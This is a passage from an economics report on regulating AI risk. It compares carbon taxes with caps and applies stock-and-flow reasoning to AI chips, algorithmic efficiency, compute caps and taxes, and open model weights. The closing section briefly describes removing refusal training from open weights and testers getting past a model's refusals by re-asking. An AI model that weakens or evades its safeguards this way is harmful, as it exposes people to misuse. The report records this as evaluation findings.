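Karp and Traeger applied this to carbon dioxide with a policy revised every five years, a discount rate of 1.5 percent and innovations that never fade. They assumed no decay because, although carbon slowly leaves the air, the warming it causes also takes time to build up, and the two effects nearly cancel. Temperature therefore rises roughly in line with total carbon emissions, by about 1.65°C per trillion tons. Their baseline puts damage at about 1 percent of world output at 2°C of warming. The marginal cost of control is still about 19,000 times as steep as yearly marginal damage.

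On these figures, an innovation that eventually lowers the marginal cost of control by \$10 a ton lowers the lasting harm from a ton by about \$1.50. If firms adopted it at once, a tax would be much better than a cap. If they adopt 30 percent of it within five years, the cost falls by \$3 in that period. The damage curve then shifts by \$1.50, half as much as the cost curve, and the tax and the cap do equally well. Karp and Traeger estimated the share adopted in five years at about 0.3, using a regression of carbon emissions on green patents.

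| Scenario | Cap is better if firms adopt less than this share in five years | Share at which a cap is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Stronger warming (2.5°C per trillion tons) | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Steeper damage (none at 1°C, 5 percent of output at 3°C) | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Stronger warming and steeper damage | Any share | 0.52 |

With a discount rate of 0.5 percent, which was the median answer in a survey of experts, the cap was better in all four scenarios at any speed of adoption.

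In the baseline, the choice between a tax and a cap is therefore close to even, but the wrong choice could do substantial damage. By Karp and Traeger's formula, if firms adopted innovations at once, the regulator's ignorance of costs would do about 26 times as much damage under a cap as under a tax. If firms adopted a quarter of them in five years, it would do about 0.4 times as much damage under a cap as under a tax.

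### A cap that moves with the permit price

The obvious remedy is a policy that responds to cost surprises by the right amount. *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2025) proposes a permit that covers a number of tons that depends on its price. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits and announces in advance how many tons each one covers at every possible market price. Firms know their own costs, so the price at which they trade reflects those costs and determines the cap.

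Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide did \$26 of lasting harm, however much was emitted. The regulator would announce that a certificate covers one ton if it trades at \$26 and one and a half tons if it trades at \$39. Firms would pay \$26 a ton in either case, as they would under a \$26 tax. If the harm per ton rises with emissions, or if high control costs are a sign that emissions will be higher for decades, the certificate should expand less. If the damage and cost curves shift by the same amount, it should always cover one ton, as under an ordinary cap.

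The line through all the best combinations of price and emissions also gives a simpler way to compare an ordinary tax with an ordinary cap. The tax is better if and only if the marginal cost of control is steeper than this line. With nearly the same inputs as in the working paper, *Smart Cap* again favours a cap if firms adopt a quarter of an innovation in five years. If they adopt half, it finds the tax and the cap almost equal, whereas the working paper favoured the tax.

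To run such a scheme, a regulator needs to know how fast technology spreads, but not the firms' costs. In the baseline, the cap should grow when certificates become expensive. With steeper damage and adoption below about 0.4, it should shrink instead, because disappointing technology now means much more carbon later. A regulator that misjudges adoption can therefore move the cap in the wrong direction. Karp and Traeger also suggested simpler versions, such as making this period's cap depend on last period's closing price.

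*Regulating Stock Externalities* (Gerlagh and Heijmans, 2018) reaches a similar policy by looking at quantities instead of prices. Only the total matters for a stock, so a ton of emissions should be worth the same to firms in every year. Firms that can move permits between years will shift emissions until today's price equals the price they expect next year. Their first-year emissions then reveal what they know about that year's costs and what they expect of the next year's. The regulator can use this information by announcing a rule that ties the second year's permits to the first year's emissions.

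In the two-year example, suppose that firms emit one unit less than planned in the first year. If the regulator believes that cost surprises last only a year, it should add 0.43 of a unit to the second year's permits, because firms have only taken advantage of a cheap year. If it believes that nine-tenths of a surprise carries over, it should remove 0.77 of a unit, because control will still be cheap. When the costs in both years are equally uncertain and the damage slope is half the slope of marginal cost, adjusting permits this way makes prices less volatile than ordinary banking does. It also reduces the expected loss by a quarter if nothing carries over, and by half if half the surprise does. But the rule fails if the whole surprise carries over. Firms will then accept any level of emissions that is the same in both years, and the regulator matches whatever they choose, so nothing determines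 the total.

### What still favours a tax

Frequent revision is a weaker argument for taxes when cost shocks last than when they fade. Karp and Traeger already let the regulator revise the policy every five years. With yearly revision, their formula still puts the tie between taxes and caps at an adoption share of about 0.32, and firms adopt less of an innovation in one year than in five. If technology spreads slowly, more frequent revision may therefore not restore the tax's lead. However, *Regulating Stock Externalities* (2021), a later version of Gerlagh and Heijmans's paper, found that a price-based instrument performs orders of magnitude better than a quantity-based one when there are many periods.

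Caps are often criticized for volatile prices, and Karp and Traeger agreed that volatility has plagued most permit systems. In their theory, part of this volatility is justified. If an innovation lowers the lasting harm from a ton of emissions, the carbon price should fall too, so a fixed tax is also a mistake. At the speed of adoption where a tax and a cap perform equally well, the best price moves about half as far as the permit price.

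The best case for the tax rests on the calibration. Newell and Pizer had already tried cost shocks that never fade and still found, on their central estimate, that a tax was better for carbon dioxide. With their slopes, discount rate and decay rate, Karp and Traeger's formula implies that a cap is better only if firms adopt less than 1 percent of an innovation within the policy period. Lasting shocks and slow adoption therefore do not overturn the old result without a damage slope about ten times steeper relative to costs, a much lower discount rate and a stock that does not decay. There are good reasons for each change, especially the last, but the discount rate is partly an ethical judgement and the damage slope is still very uncertain.

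The adoption share is also shaky, and Karp and Traeger called it a "guesstimate". They based it on American emissions between 1995 and 2010 and on patents registered in the United States, Europe and Japan, but unpatented innovations may spread faster. They also modelled only technology shocks, reasoning that governments can deal with recessions separately by tying a cap to economic output. If governments don't do that, they face a mixture of lasting and passing shocks, which strengthens the case for a tax.

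### Where economists stand on carbon

Most economists still seem to prefer a carbon tax to a cap, though the evidence here is the impressions of economists who question that view, not a poll. Gordon (2024), in *Carbon Taxes*, wrote that there "seems to be a consensus among economists" in support of a carbon tax, and *Smart Cap* describes the superiority of taxes as a widely held belief, which it disputes. Gordon also set out reasons why quantity targets might be better. One, unrelated to slopes or shocks, is that a tax high enough to correct the harm to the whole world would be far higher than any single country would choose in its own interest.

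Governments have been less convinced than economists of the case for taxes. Past international climate agreements set quantities, and in the European Union a carbon tax needs unanimous approval, while a simple majority can change a cap. Karp and Traeger argued that the case for taxing carbon dioxide is much weaker than economists had thought, but they did not claim that caps are always better.

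## AI chips in use: a stock that multiplies within a year

The usual case for taxing carbon dioxide starts from a stock so large that one year's emissions hardly change it. Of the things that accumulate in AI, specialised data-centre chips are the easiest to compare with that stock, because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and the largest seller reports its revenue every quarter. The stock-to-flow ratio estimated from such data is far lower for chips than for carbon.

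### How many chips there are

Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, weights each chip by its peak number of 8-bit arithmetic operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

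According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total tripled during 2025, so about 13 million were sold that year, 2.7 times as many as in 2024. Because chips take time to install, probably only about 12 to 16 million were running at the end of the year.

Growth has slowed a little since then. A Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says the total computing power of all chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated that sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, which suggests a total of roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

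Additions are growing at a similar pace. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Spending doesn't suggest that growth will end soon either. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* puts the capital expenditure of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 at \$230 billion, 118 percent more than a year earlier.

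### How good the estimates are

Chip companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI usually estimates it from revenue. For Nvidia, it divides the company's AI computing revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and for Amazon's it relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed.

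Nvidia's shipment figures are one good check on Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. The model described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Prices are the main difficulty. Huang's figure of \$100 billion in Hopper revenue implies \$25,000 a chip, but Epoch AI's breakdown of revenue attributes \$126 billion to Hopper, which would mean either a price closer to \$30,000 or a million more chips.

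Estimates for other companies are less certain. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, two months after raising its estimate of the capacity of Google's chips by 36 percent, according to its *Changelog*. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

The stock-to-flow ratio is more reliable than the total because it depends only on growth. Overestimating every year's sales by 30 percent has no effect on it, and an error in recent sales alone has only a small one. If companies added a third less in 2025 than Epoch AI estimated, the stock still grew 2.3-fold.

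### How long chips last

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. This is a judgement rather than a measured failure rate, and Epoch AI says the exact figures are controversial. If the estimate is right, between a sixth and a third of the chips would go out of use each year once the stock stopped growing, compared with 0.83 percent a year for the excess carbon dioxide in the air.

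At present the share is far smaller because most chips are new. In a stock that triples every year, only 1/27 of the computing power is more than three years old, so even if every chip failed after three years, the stock would be only 4 percent smaller than total sales. Epoch AI therefore does not subtract retired chips.

Old chips also lose importance long before they fail, because newer chips outnumber and outperform them. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI found that, at that rate, older generations tend to make up less than half of the total about four years after their introduction.

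### The ratio for chips

If a stock grows by a factor $G$ in a year and loses nothing, the year's additions are $G-1$ times the stock at the start. The stock-to-flow ratio is then

$$\frac{1}{G-1},$$

and halving the year's additions would make the year-end stock smaller by a share of $(G-1)/(2G)$. In 2025, $G$ was about 3. For every chip in existence at the start of the year, companies added two, so the ratio was 0.5. If they had added only one, the year would have ended with two chips instead of three.

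| Stock | Growth in a year | Stock-to-flow ratio | Cut in year-end stock from halving one year's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess carbon dioxide, 1998 | 3 percent | 34 | 1.4 percent |
| AI chips, 2025 | 3-fold | 0.5 | 33 percent |
| AI chips, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 0.6 | 31 percent |
| The same chips, by capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 0.3 | 39 percent |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of how many long tasks a chip can serve at once when running a model, which depends on fast memory and quick communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips is worth eight H200s, an improved version of the H100. This capacity is theoretical, and a GB300 reached only about half of it when Epoch AI tested it with an actual model, Kimi K3. Epoch AI also expects this measure to grow more slowly from now on, since Nvidia's next generation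 offers a gain of about 2.2-fold. A regulator that wants to control the chip stock would first have to decide which of its properties is dangerous.

In any of these units, the ratio is far below the 20 that Newell and Pizer took as the mark of a stock problem. For the ratio to reach 20, annual additions would have to fall to 5 percent of the stock, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year, given the about 31 million sold by mid-2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million Google chips alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

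The ratio of the stock to yearly additions would also stay well below 20 if spending on chips levelled off. Epoch AI considers it possible that spending will stop growing within a few years, since it already approaches \$1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output. But chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so if that continued, constant spending would still buy 30 percent more computing power every year. The stock could then never exceed about 3.3 times the yearly additions, even if chips lasted for ever. If additions themselves stayed constant, lifespans of three to six years would limit the ratio to between 3 and 6. The ratio could reach 20 only while the stock was shrinking because companies were replacing far fewer chips than wore out.

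### What happens to the flat damage curve

With a ratio this low, a regulator can't treat marginal damage as nearly fixed within the year, as it can for carbon dioxide. Newell and Pizer assumed for carbon that marginal damage is proportional to the stock. Under that assumption, marginal damage from chips would triple in a year like 2025, and it would end the year 17 percent higher than planned if companies bought a quarter more chips than the regulator expected. Carbon emissions a quarter higher than expected would raise marginal damage by 0.7 percent.

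Revising the tax more often would help less than one might expect. A chip stock growing 2.6-fold a year grows by 5 percent in about 19 days, so a regulator would have to reset the tax that often to keep additions between revisions as small, relative to the stock, as Newell and Pizer's condition requires.

Surplus chips also wear out faster than carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, which favours a tax because mistakes don't last as long. With a decay rate between a sixth and a third, a discount rate of 5 percent and a constant damage slope, the persistence factor is between 1.7 and 3, compared with 21 for a stock that never decays.

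The ratio removes the standard reason for assuming that yearly marginal damage is flat, but it does not show that it is steep. The slope depends on how danger rises with the number of chips, which nobody has measured. If each additional chip adds the same amount of danger, marginal damage is flat however fast the stock grows, and Weitzman's rule favours a tax. If danger rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of the stock, each chip adds less than the one before, which favours a tax even more. The case for a cap is strongest if danger jumps once some actor has enough chips to do something new. In that case the speed of growth matters a great deal, because a stock growing by a few percent a year would take decades to reach a threshold at ten times its current size, while one growing 2.6-fold a year would take less than two and a half years.

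### Chips are potential, not harm

As AI chips accumulate, so does the ability to train and run AI systems, and whether this is dangerous depends on what people do with it. Chips do no harm while they are in a warehouse or switched off, whereas carbon dioxide warms the planet without anybody doing anything further.

Much of that ability is used for ordinary purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was about 10 to 15 percent. Meta owned roughly 10 percent of all AI compute, but in mid-2025 it used about half of that to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. If the worry is the most advanced models, a tax on every chip would therefore fall largely on activities that have little to do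 with them.

However, a chip used harmlessly today can be used harmfully later. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a rival developer. That one contract moved all of the capacity from one company's models to another's, and a cloud provider can reassign chips from weather forecasts to training runs in much the same way. Chips can also accumulate unused during a pause on training. A regulator therefore has reason to monitor the whole stock, even if it restricts only some uses.

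AI chips in use can be counted, though imperfectly. Five designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Since 2022, 72 percent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the location of some chips uncertain. China recorded \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes as consistent with more than \$3 billion of smuggled chips. At \$30,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips, or half a percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling on this scale matters for export controls but hardly affects a measure of the world's total.

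Unlike carbon dioxide, chips can be switched off, so a regulator can act on how people use the stock as well as on its growth. This raises the question of whether to tax the hardware or its use.

### Taxing the hardware or taxing its use

"Compute tax" can mean either. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates the two because their effects are very different. The paper is about how governments can raise money if AI takes over much of the work that people now do and pay tax on. It explicitly leaves out taxes meant to correct harm from AI, including the risk of human extinction.

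Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on owning computing hardware as a tax on capital. If it reduces the ordinary return on data centres, companies build fewer of them, and less is produced later. A tax only on profits above that return would not have this effect. A tax on use falls on what the chips produce, such as tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model generates. If it applies only when people buy AI services for themselves, it is a tax on consumption and leaves companies free to choose the cheapest way to produce. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommended taxing final use, with a business exemption like the one in a value-added tax, and keeping hardware taxes in reserve.

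Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if autonomous AI systems come to own most of the capital and use its output for their own purposes. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, and a tax on these systems' capital would become the main source of revenue. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year.

The stock and flow of AI chips differ somewhat from those in the economics of pollution. A carbon tax falls on additions to the stock, so the equivalent for chips would be a tax on each new chip when it is sold. This would slow the growth of the stock without charging owners again every year. An annual tax on ownership would also encourage companies to retire old chips, and a tax on use would encourage them to leave chips idle.

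Which of these is best for reducing risk may have little to do with which is best for raising revenue. A training run is a business use, so Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax would exempt it, and they also suggested exempting AI development from taxes on hardware. Someone worried about dangerous models would want the opposite, a tax on the training run rather than on a customer's request for a recipe. This is compatible with their argument, since one of the standard lessons they list for today's economies is that taxing activities that harm others can make the economy more efficient.

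The economist Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, objected to taxing either AI hardware or its use. He considered the hardware tax about as bad as a tax can be. Compute goes into drug discovery, fraud detection, logistics and much else, so the tax would raise costs at every later stage of production. Data centres can also move abroad, and if investors respond by building less, workers bear part of the cost through lower wages. He thought that a tax on use, once businesses are exempt, is just an ordinary sales tax or value-added tax on AI services and shouldn't be called a compute tax.

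Most of this concerns revenue. The objection about production costs no longer applies if compute does harm that its owners don't pay for, because higher costs later on are then the purpose of the tax. Albrecht accepted Pigou's principle but doubted that the marginal damage of compute is positive. Chipmakers may learn from one another's production, and businesses that use cheap compute may invent things whose value the chipmakers never collect. Both would justify a subsidy, but he didn't propose one because he distrusts arguments from externalities in either direction. Deciding whether to tax or subsidize compute would require an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

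His practical objections apply to a risk tax as much as to a revenue tax. He asked whether a law would count a graphics chip rendering a video game, a phone correcting spelling or a company's cloud software. A narrow definition would let firms relabel their compute, and a broad one would tax everything with a processor. A hardware tax is easier to define because there are few chip designers, so a government could name the chip models and collect the tax from the seller. If the tax also covered exports, an American tax on Nvidia's chips would still apply when the buyer built the data centre in Canada or the Gulf, though it would not cover Huawei's chips. A tax on use, or permits for large training runs, could not rely on a short list of sellers, and the regulator would need to know what each data centre was doing.

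## Algorithms: knowledge that does not wear out

A data centre's capabilities depend on its owner's methods as well as its chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Researchers call physical compute multiplied by efficiency "effective compute". The developer's effective compute has tripled too, because the old methods would have needed three times as many chips to get the same result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to a larger fleet of hardware.

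A new chip adds only its own computing power to the stock, while a new method raises the output of every chip whose owner adopts it, including chips sold years ago. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training method in their next run, and that a cheaper way of running models lowers their costs immediately.

### How methods accumulate and spread

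Any number of laboratories can use a method without using it up, and nobody has to discover it twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A new developer can use both without repeating the research.

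Methods spread through published papers and through researchers who change employers. Rivals who know that a result is possible can also imitate it without knowing how the first company achieved it. Another route is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from but took 3 percent as much compute to train (Anson Ho, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, 2026).

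Developers share part of the stock of algorithmic knowledge, but companies keep some methods private until an employee leaves with them or someone publishes or copies them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Progress common to all developers raised effective compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. But among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others.

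### How fast efficiency improves

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) has the longest series. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a curve relating a model's errors to its size and training data, allowing both to become more effective each year. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year.

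That estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason step by step. It also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

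Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included newer models by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in size, so they show how much capability rises with compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of the improvement that compute could not explain came to 0.297 units a year. Achieving that with compute alone would have taken

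$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

times as much of it each year. The plausible range runs from 1 to 50 because the calculation depends on just 12 Llama models, and the newest family gives a rate of about 20. For the most efficient models at any time, as opposed to the most capable, the central estimate is 9.

Aaron Scher estimated algorithmic progress more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by 57-fold in an average weighted by his judgement of each level.

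The rates range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the level, and single models can distort them. For example, xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point for one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, a difference that a week of discoveries can't explain. The *Rosetta Stone* had tried nearly the same method, found a median of 10 with a range from 2 to 400, and put the result in an appendix as unreliable. Scher replied that 12 Llama models were hardly a better basis for an estimate. His best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

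Unlike the earlier studies, Scher measured how quickly developers catch up, meaning how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. A separate question is how fast better methods improve the most capable models at a given level of compute. Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, which helps followers much more than leaders. A government should care about the rate of catching up if it wants to keep small developers from copying a dangerous capability, and about the rate of frontier progress if it wants to stop anybody from going further.

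Models also become more efficient to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and that algorithms account for about 3-fold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Tadepalli combined an estimate for running models with three for training and got about 2.5-fold a year.

| Source | What improves | Yearly gain | Range |
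|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training of the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Training, for catching up | 16× or 57× | 2–200× |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training and better data | 10× | 2–50× |

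The estimates overlap too much to settle the rate. Threefold is a reasonable figure for pre-training alone. The higher figures include more sources of improvement, though part of the difference may come from developers training their models to do well on the tests.

### A cap that has to shrink

The largest training runs have probably already exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose a government caps every model's training compute at that amount for three years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers at the cap will have $3^3 = 27$ times as much effective compute at the end as at the start. If it grows sixfold each year, they will have 216 times as much.

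| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a constant cap after three years | Cap that would hold effective compute still | How fast that cap falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $2.7\times10^{27}$ FLOP | $3.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP | 9 percent a month |
| 6× | $2.2\times10^{28}$ FLOP | $4.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP | 14 percent a month |
| 10× | $10^{29}$ FLOP | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 17 percent a month |

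An error in the regulator's estimate of algorithmic progress compounds each year. If the regulator lowers the compute cap threefold a year while efficiency grows sixfold, developers will have eight times the intended effective compute after three years. If the two rates are reversed, they will have an eighth of it, and the regulator will have banned models that it meant to allow.

A shrinking cap is also harder to enforce. Suppose a run at the original cap uses 30,000 chips for three months. Three years later, training an equally capable model in the same time takes about 1,100 chips at the threefold rate and 140 at the sixfold rate, so inspectors have to watch much smaller data centres. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) expects limits on compute to become unworkable if progress continues long enough, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous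 model.

How much a constant cap would slow progress is disputed. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would still deliver about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. Over three years that would add up to 0.9 units, about one and a half times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues instead attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, which would make a cap far more effective. But the compute used by the top models in their data grew about 5,000-fold in about two years, while the largest training runs have grown only about fivefold a year. Their comparison therefore probably starts from an unusually small model and overstates the contribution of compute.

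A constant tax per FLOP weakens in a similar way. If the tax is \$1 per $10^{18}$ FLOP, the charge on a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is \$100 million. Three years later, the charge on an equally capable model is \$3.7 million if efficiency has tripled each year and about \$460,000 if it has grown sixfold each year. To keep the charge constant, the government would have to raise the tax to \$27 per $10^{18}$ FLOP in the first case and \$216 in the second.

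Unlike a cap, a tax lets the number of FLOP change. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which demand for effective compute rises when its price falls by 1 percent. If efficiency grows by a factor $A$ while the price of a FLOP, including tax, stays the same, demand for effective compute grows by a factor of $A^{\varepsilon}$ and demand for FLOP by $A^{\varepsilon-1}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the number of FLOP stays the same, as under a constant cap. The tax is looser than the cap if $\varepsilon$ is above 1 and tighter if it is below 1. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, for example, tripling efficiency raises FLOP 1.7-fold and effective compute 5.2-fold. Spending on AI has soared while effective compute has become much cheaper, which fits a value above 1, but spending may also have risen because models became useful for more things.

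### Would a limit on compute slow the research?

These examples assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models and found that these together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that the improvements they had not tested added less than another tenfold.

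Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help only with more compute. The main one is the switch in 2017 from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP. By extrapolation, this switch and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured in logarithms. Part of what looks like steady invention would then come from running old inventions at a larger scale, and that part would stop under a constant cap.

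However, they trained no model with more than $10^{18}$ FLOP and extrapolated to $10^{23}$. They also did not test better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. He points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. If that is typical, a cap per model hides some discoveries because nobody is allowed to run the test that would reveal them.

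It is less clear whether more researchers could make up for less compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily AI companies replace one with the other as their relative prices change. In the baseline model, they are strong substitutes. In a second model, which allows for the rising cost of frontier experiments, they are such strong complements that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would work with twice the labour or compute.

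Whether a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress matters for policy. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiments drive algorithmic progress and measures capability by the length of task that a model can complete. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length, or cuts it by about 45 percent if human researchers matter too. Tadepalli studied whether AI systems doing research could make progress accelerate even with fixed compute. This happened in 49 percent of his simulations, a share that he warns is not a probability. His model leaves out the need for experimental compute, so the result can't show whether a limit on compute would prevent the acceleration.

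A limit on each model's training compute does not restrict a company's total research. The company could use its spare chips to run thousands of smaller experiments, or to run AI systems that do research. A cap on all compute would restrict research as well as training, but it would also restrict the many harmless uses of chips.

Governments could instead restrict the research directly. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be easier because few people can advance the frontier. But some of them might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and the tracking would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

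### Obsolete methods and lasting gains

Methods go out of date, as the LSTM did, but replacing them does not lose the efficiency they provided. Developers switch because the new method is better, and they can return to the old one if it isn't. Some private know-how may disappear when a team breaks up. Otherwise the decay rate is close to zero, and Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "Almost Impossible" to reverse.

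At a discount rate of 5 percent, that decay rate gives a persistence factor of about 21, but the stock-to-flow ratio is only 0.5 if efficiency triples in a year and 0.2 if it grows sixfold. Algorithms therefore last even longer than carbon dioxide and accumulate as fast as chips, so a mistake made in one year has a large and lasting effect. Effective compute is the product of the two stocks, chips and algorithms. If the computing power of the world's chips grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows about eightfold.

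A discovery is therefore a lasting cost shock, the kind that strengthened the case for capping carbon dioxide. But a cheaper solar panel lowers both the cost of giving up a ton of emissions and the harm from a ton. A better training method instead raises the cost of giving up a FLOP, because each FLOP becomes more valuable to the developer. It also makes each FLOP more dangerous if danger depends on effective compute.

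Suppose a regulator has found the level of effective compute beyond which the benefit of more no longer justifies the risk. If a discovery then triples efficiency, developers can reach that level with a third of the FLOP, so the best number of FLOP falls by two thirds, ignoring the savings on chips and electricity. A fixed cap leaves the number of FLOP where it was, which is now too high. Under a fixed tax, the number rises if $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, even though it should fall.

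## Released model weights: a stock that cannot be recalled

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use the model without owning the chips or knowing the methods used to train it. Many leading developers keep their weights private and give customers access through an interface, so they can withdraw the model later. Others publish their weights.

### One release and its copies

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Within weeks the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model without using Z.ai's own service, and the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) rated it the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks at the time. Nobody needs Z.ai's service or permission to run the model.

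Z.ai can still take down the original files, stop offering GLM-5.2 to its own customers, and train its successor to refuse more requests. None of this affects the copies other people hold. People can pass those copies on and run them on private computers, so download counts from public sites don't measure the size of the stock. A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, and repair a safeguard when somebody finds a way around it. UK AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

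Anyone with a copy of the weights can also modify the model, often easily reversing the training that teaches it to decline harmful requests, and publish the result as a new file. UK AISI's testers had little need to modify models because safeguards rarely got in their way. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a task, they asked again a few times.

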